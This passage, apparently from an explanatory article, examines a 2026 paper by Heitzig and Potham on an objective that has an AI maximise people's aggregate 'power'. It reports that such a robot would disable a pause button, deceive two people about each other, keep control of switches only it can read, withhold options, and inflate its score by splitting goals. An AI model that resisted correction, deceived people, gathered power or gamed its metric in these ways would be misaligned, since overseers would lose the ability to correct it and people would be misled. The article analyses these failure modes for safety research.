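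The robot also disables the pause button if it expects people to use it too often. In one example, the person can effectively attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven. (The 2026 paper labels these figures as power, which it measures in bits, but uses them in its calculation as numbers of goals. If they were bits, the limit would be about one in a thousand.) The robot tolerates fewer pauses the more helpful it believes it is, so a robot that overestimates its usefulness would resist correction when people most need to correct it.

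The robot would also withhold some options for the person's protection. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has an effective 100 goals while awake and the robot is far-sighted, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. This prevents accidents and rash decisions, but it would also override someone who had thought carefully about the choice.

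Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms too, because people can achieve more of their goals when they know what to expect from each other. Their argument for this is informal.

### Deception and the robot's own power

Heitzig and Potham also derive some less welcome incentives. In one example, the robot gains by deceiving people. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other not to.

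If the two people's expectations about each other are correct, one cooperates and the other doesn't. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −log₂(1 + 9) = −3.3 bits. If the robot convinces both of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and P rises to −1.8 bits. The robot therefore prefers that both people believe something false. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising it for the gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts.

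The robot may also acquire more power than the people it serves. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each containing three switches with labels a person can read and five with labels only the robot can read. It hands over the three readable switches because this increases the person's power. It keeps the other five because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help the person. After ten boxes, the person has 30 switches and the robot has 50. If the next box opens only after the robot has flipped its own switches, the robot will flip them. The objective neither rewards nor penalises the robot for its own power. An AI that does research could get ahead of people in the same way, by making discoveries that only it can understand.

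Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power as L measures it. This reply assumes that L measures power correctly, which someone who objects to the deception would dispute. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

They also propose using the scores as a limit on an assistant rather than as its goal. The assistant could work for its user as usual but avoid any action expected to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This would give bystanders some protection without making the assistant serve everyone equally. However, one person's losses could still be offset by gains to enough others.

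### Who writes the list of goals

A robot that can influence the list of possible goals could raise its score by splitting one goal into many. Suppose a person can reach the kitchen but not the garden, and being in each place counts as one goal. Their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the robot replaces "be in the kitchen" with eight goals, one for each floor tile, and the person can reach any tile they choose, their power rises to 3 bits even though they still can't reach the garden.

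The axioms don't prevent this, because they count all goals equally and include no rule for when two goals are different enough to list separately. They don't prevent omissions either, because adding an unattainable goal never changes the score.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training the robot's model of the world and choosing the goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate versions of both, and so lead to wishful thinking. As one remedy, they consider removing the separate list of goals and treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The robot would then have no list to edit, but the score would depend on how finely its model divides the world into states. The score would also count every pattern of switches on the toggle board as something a person might want.
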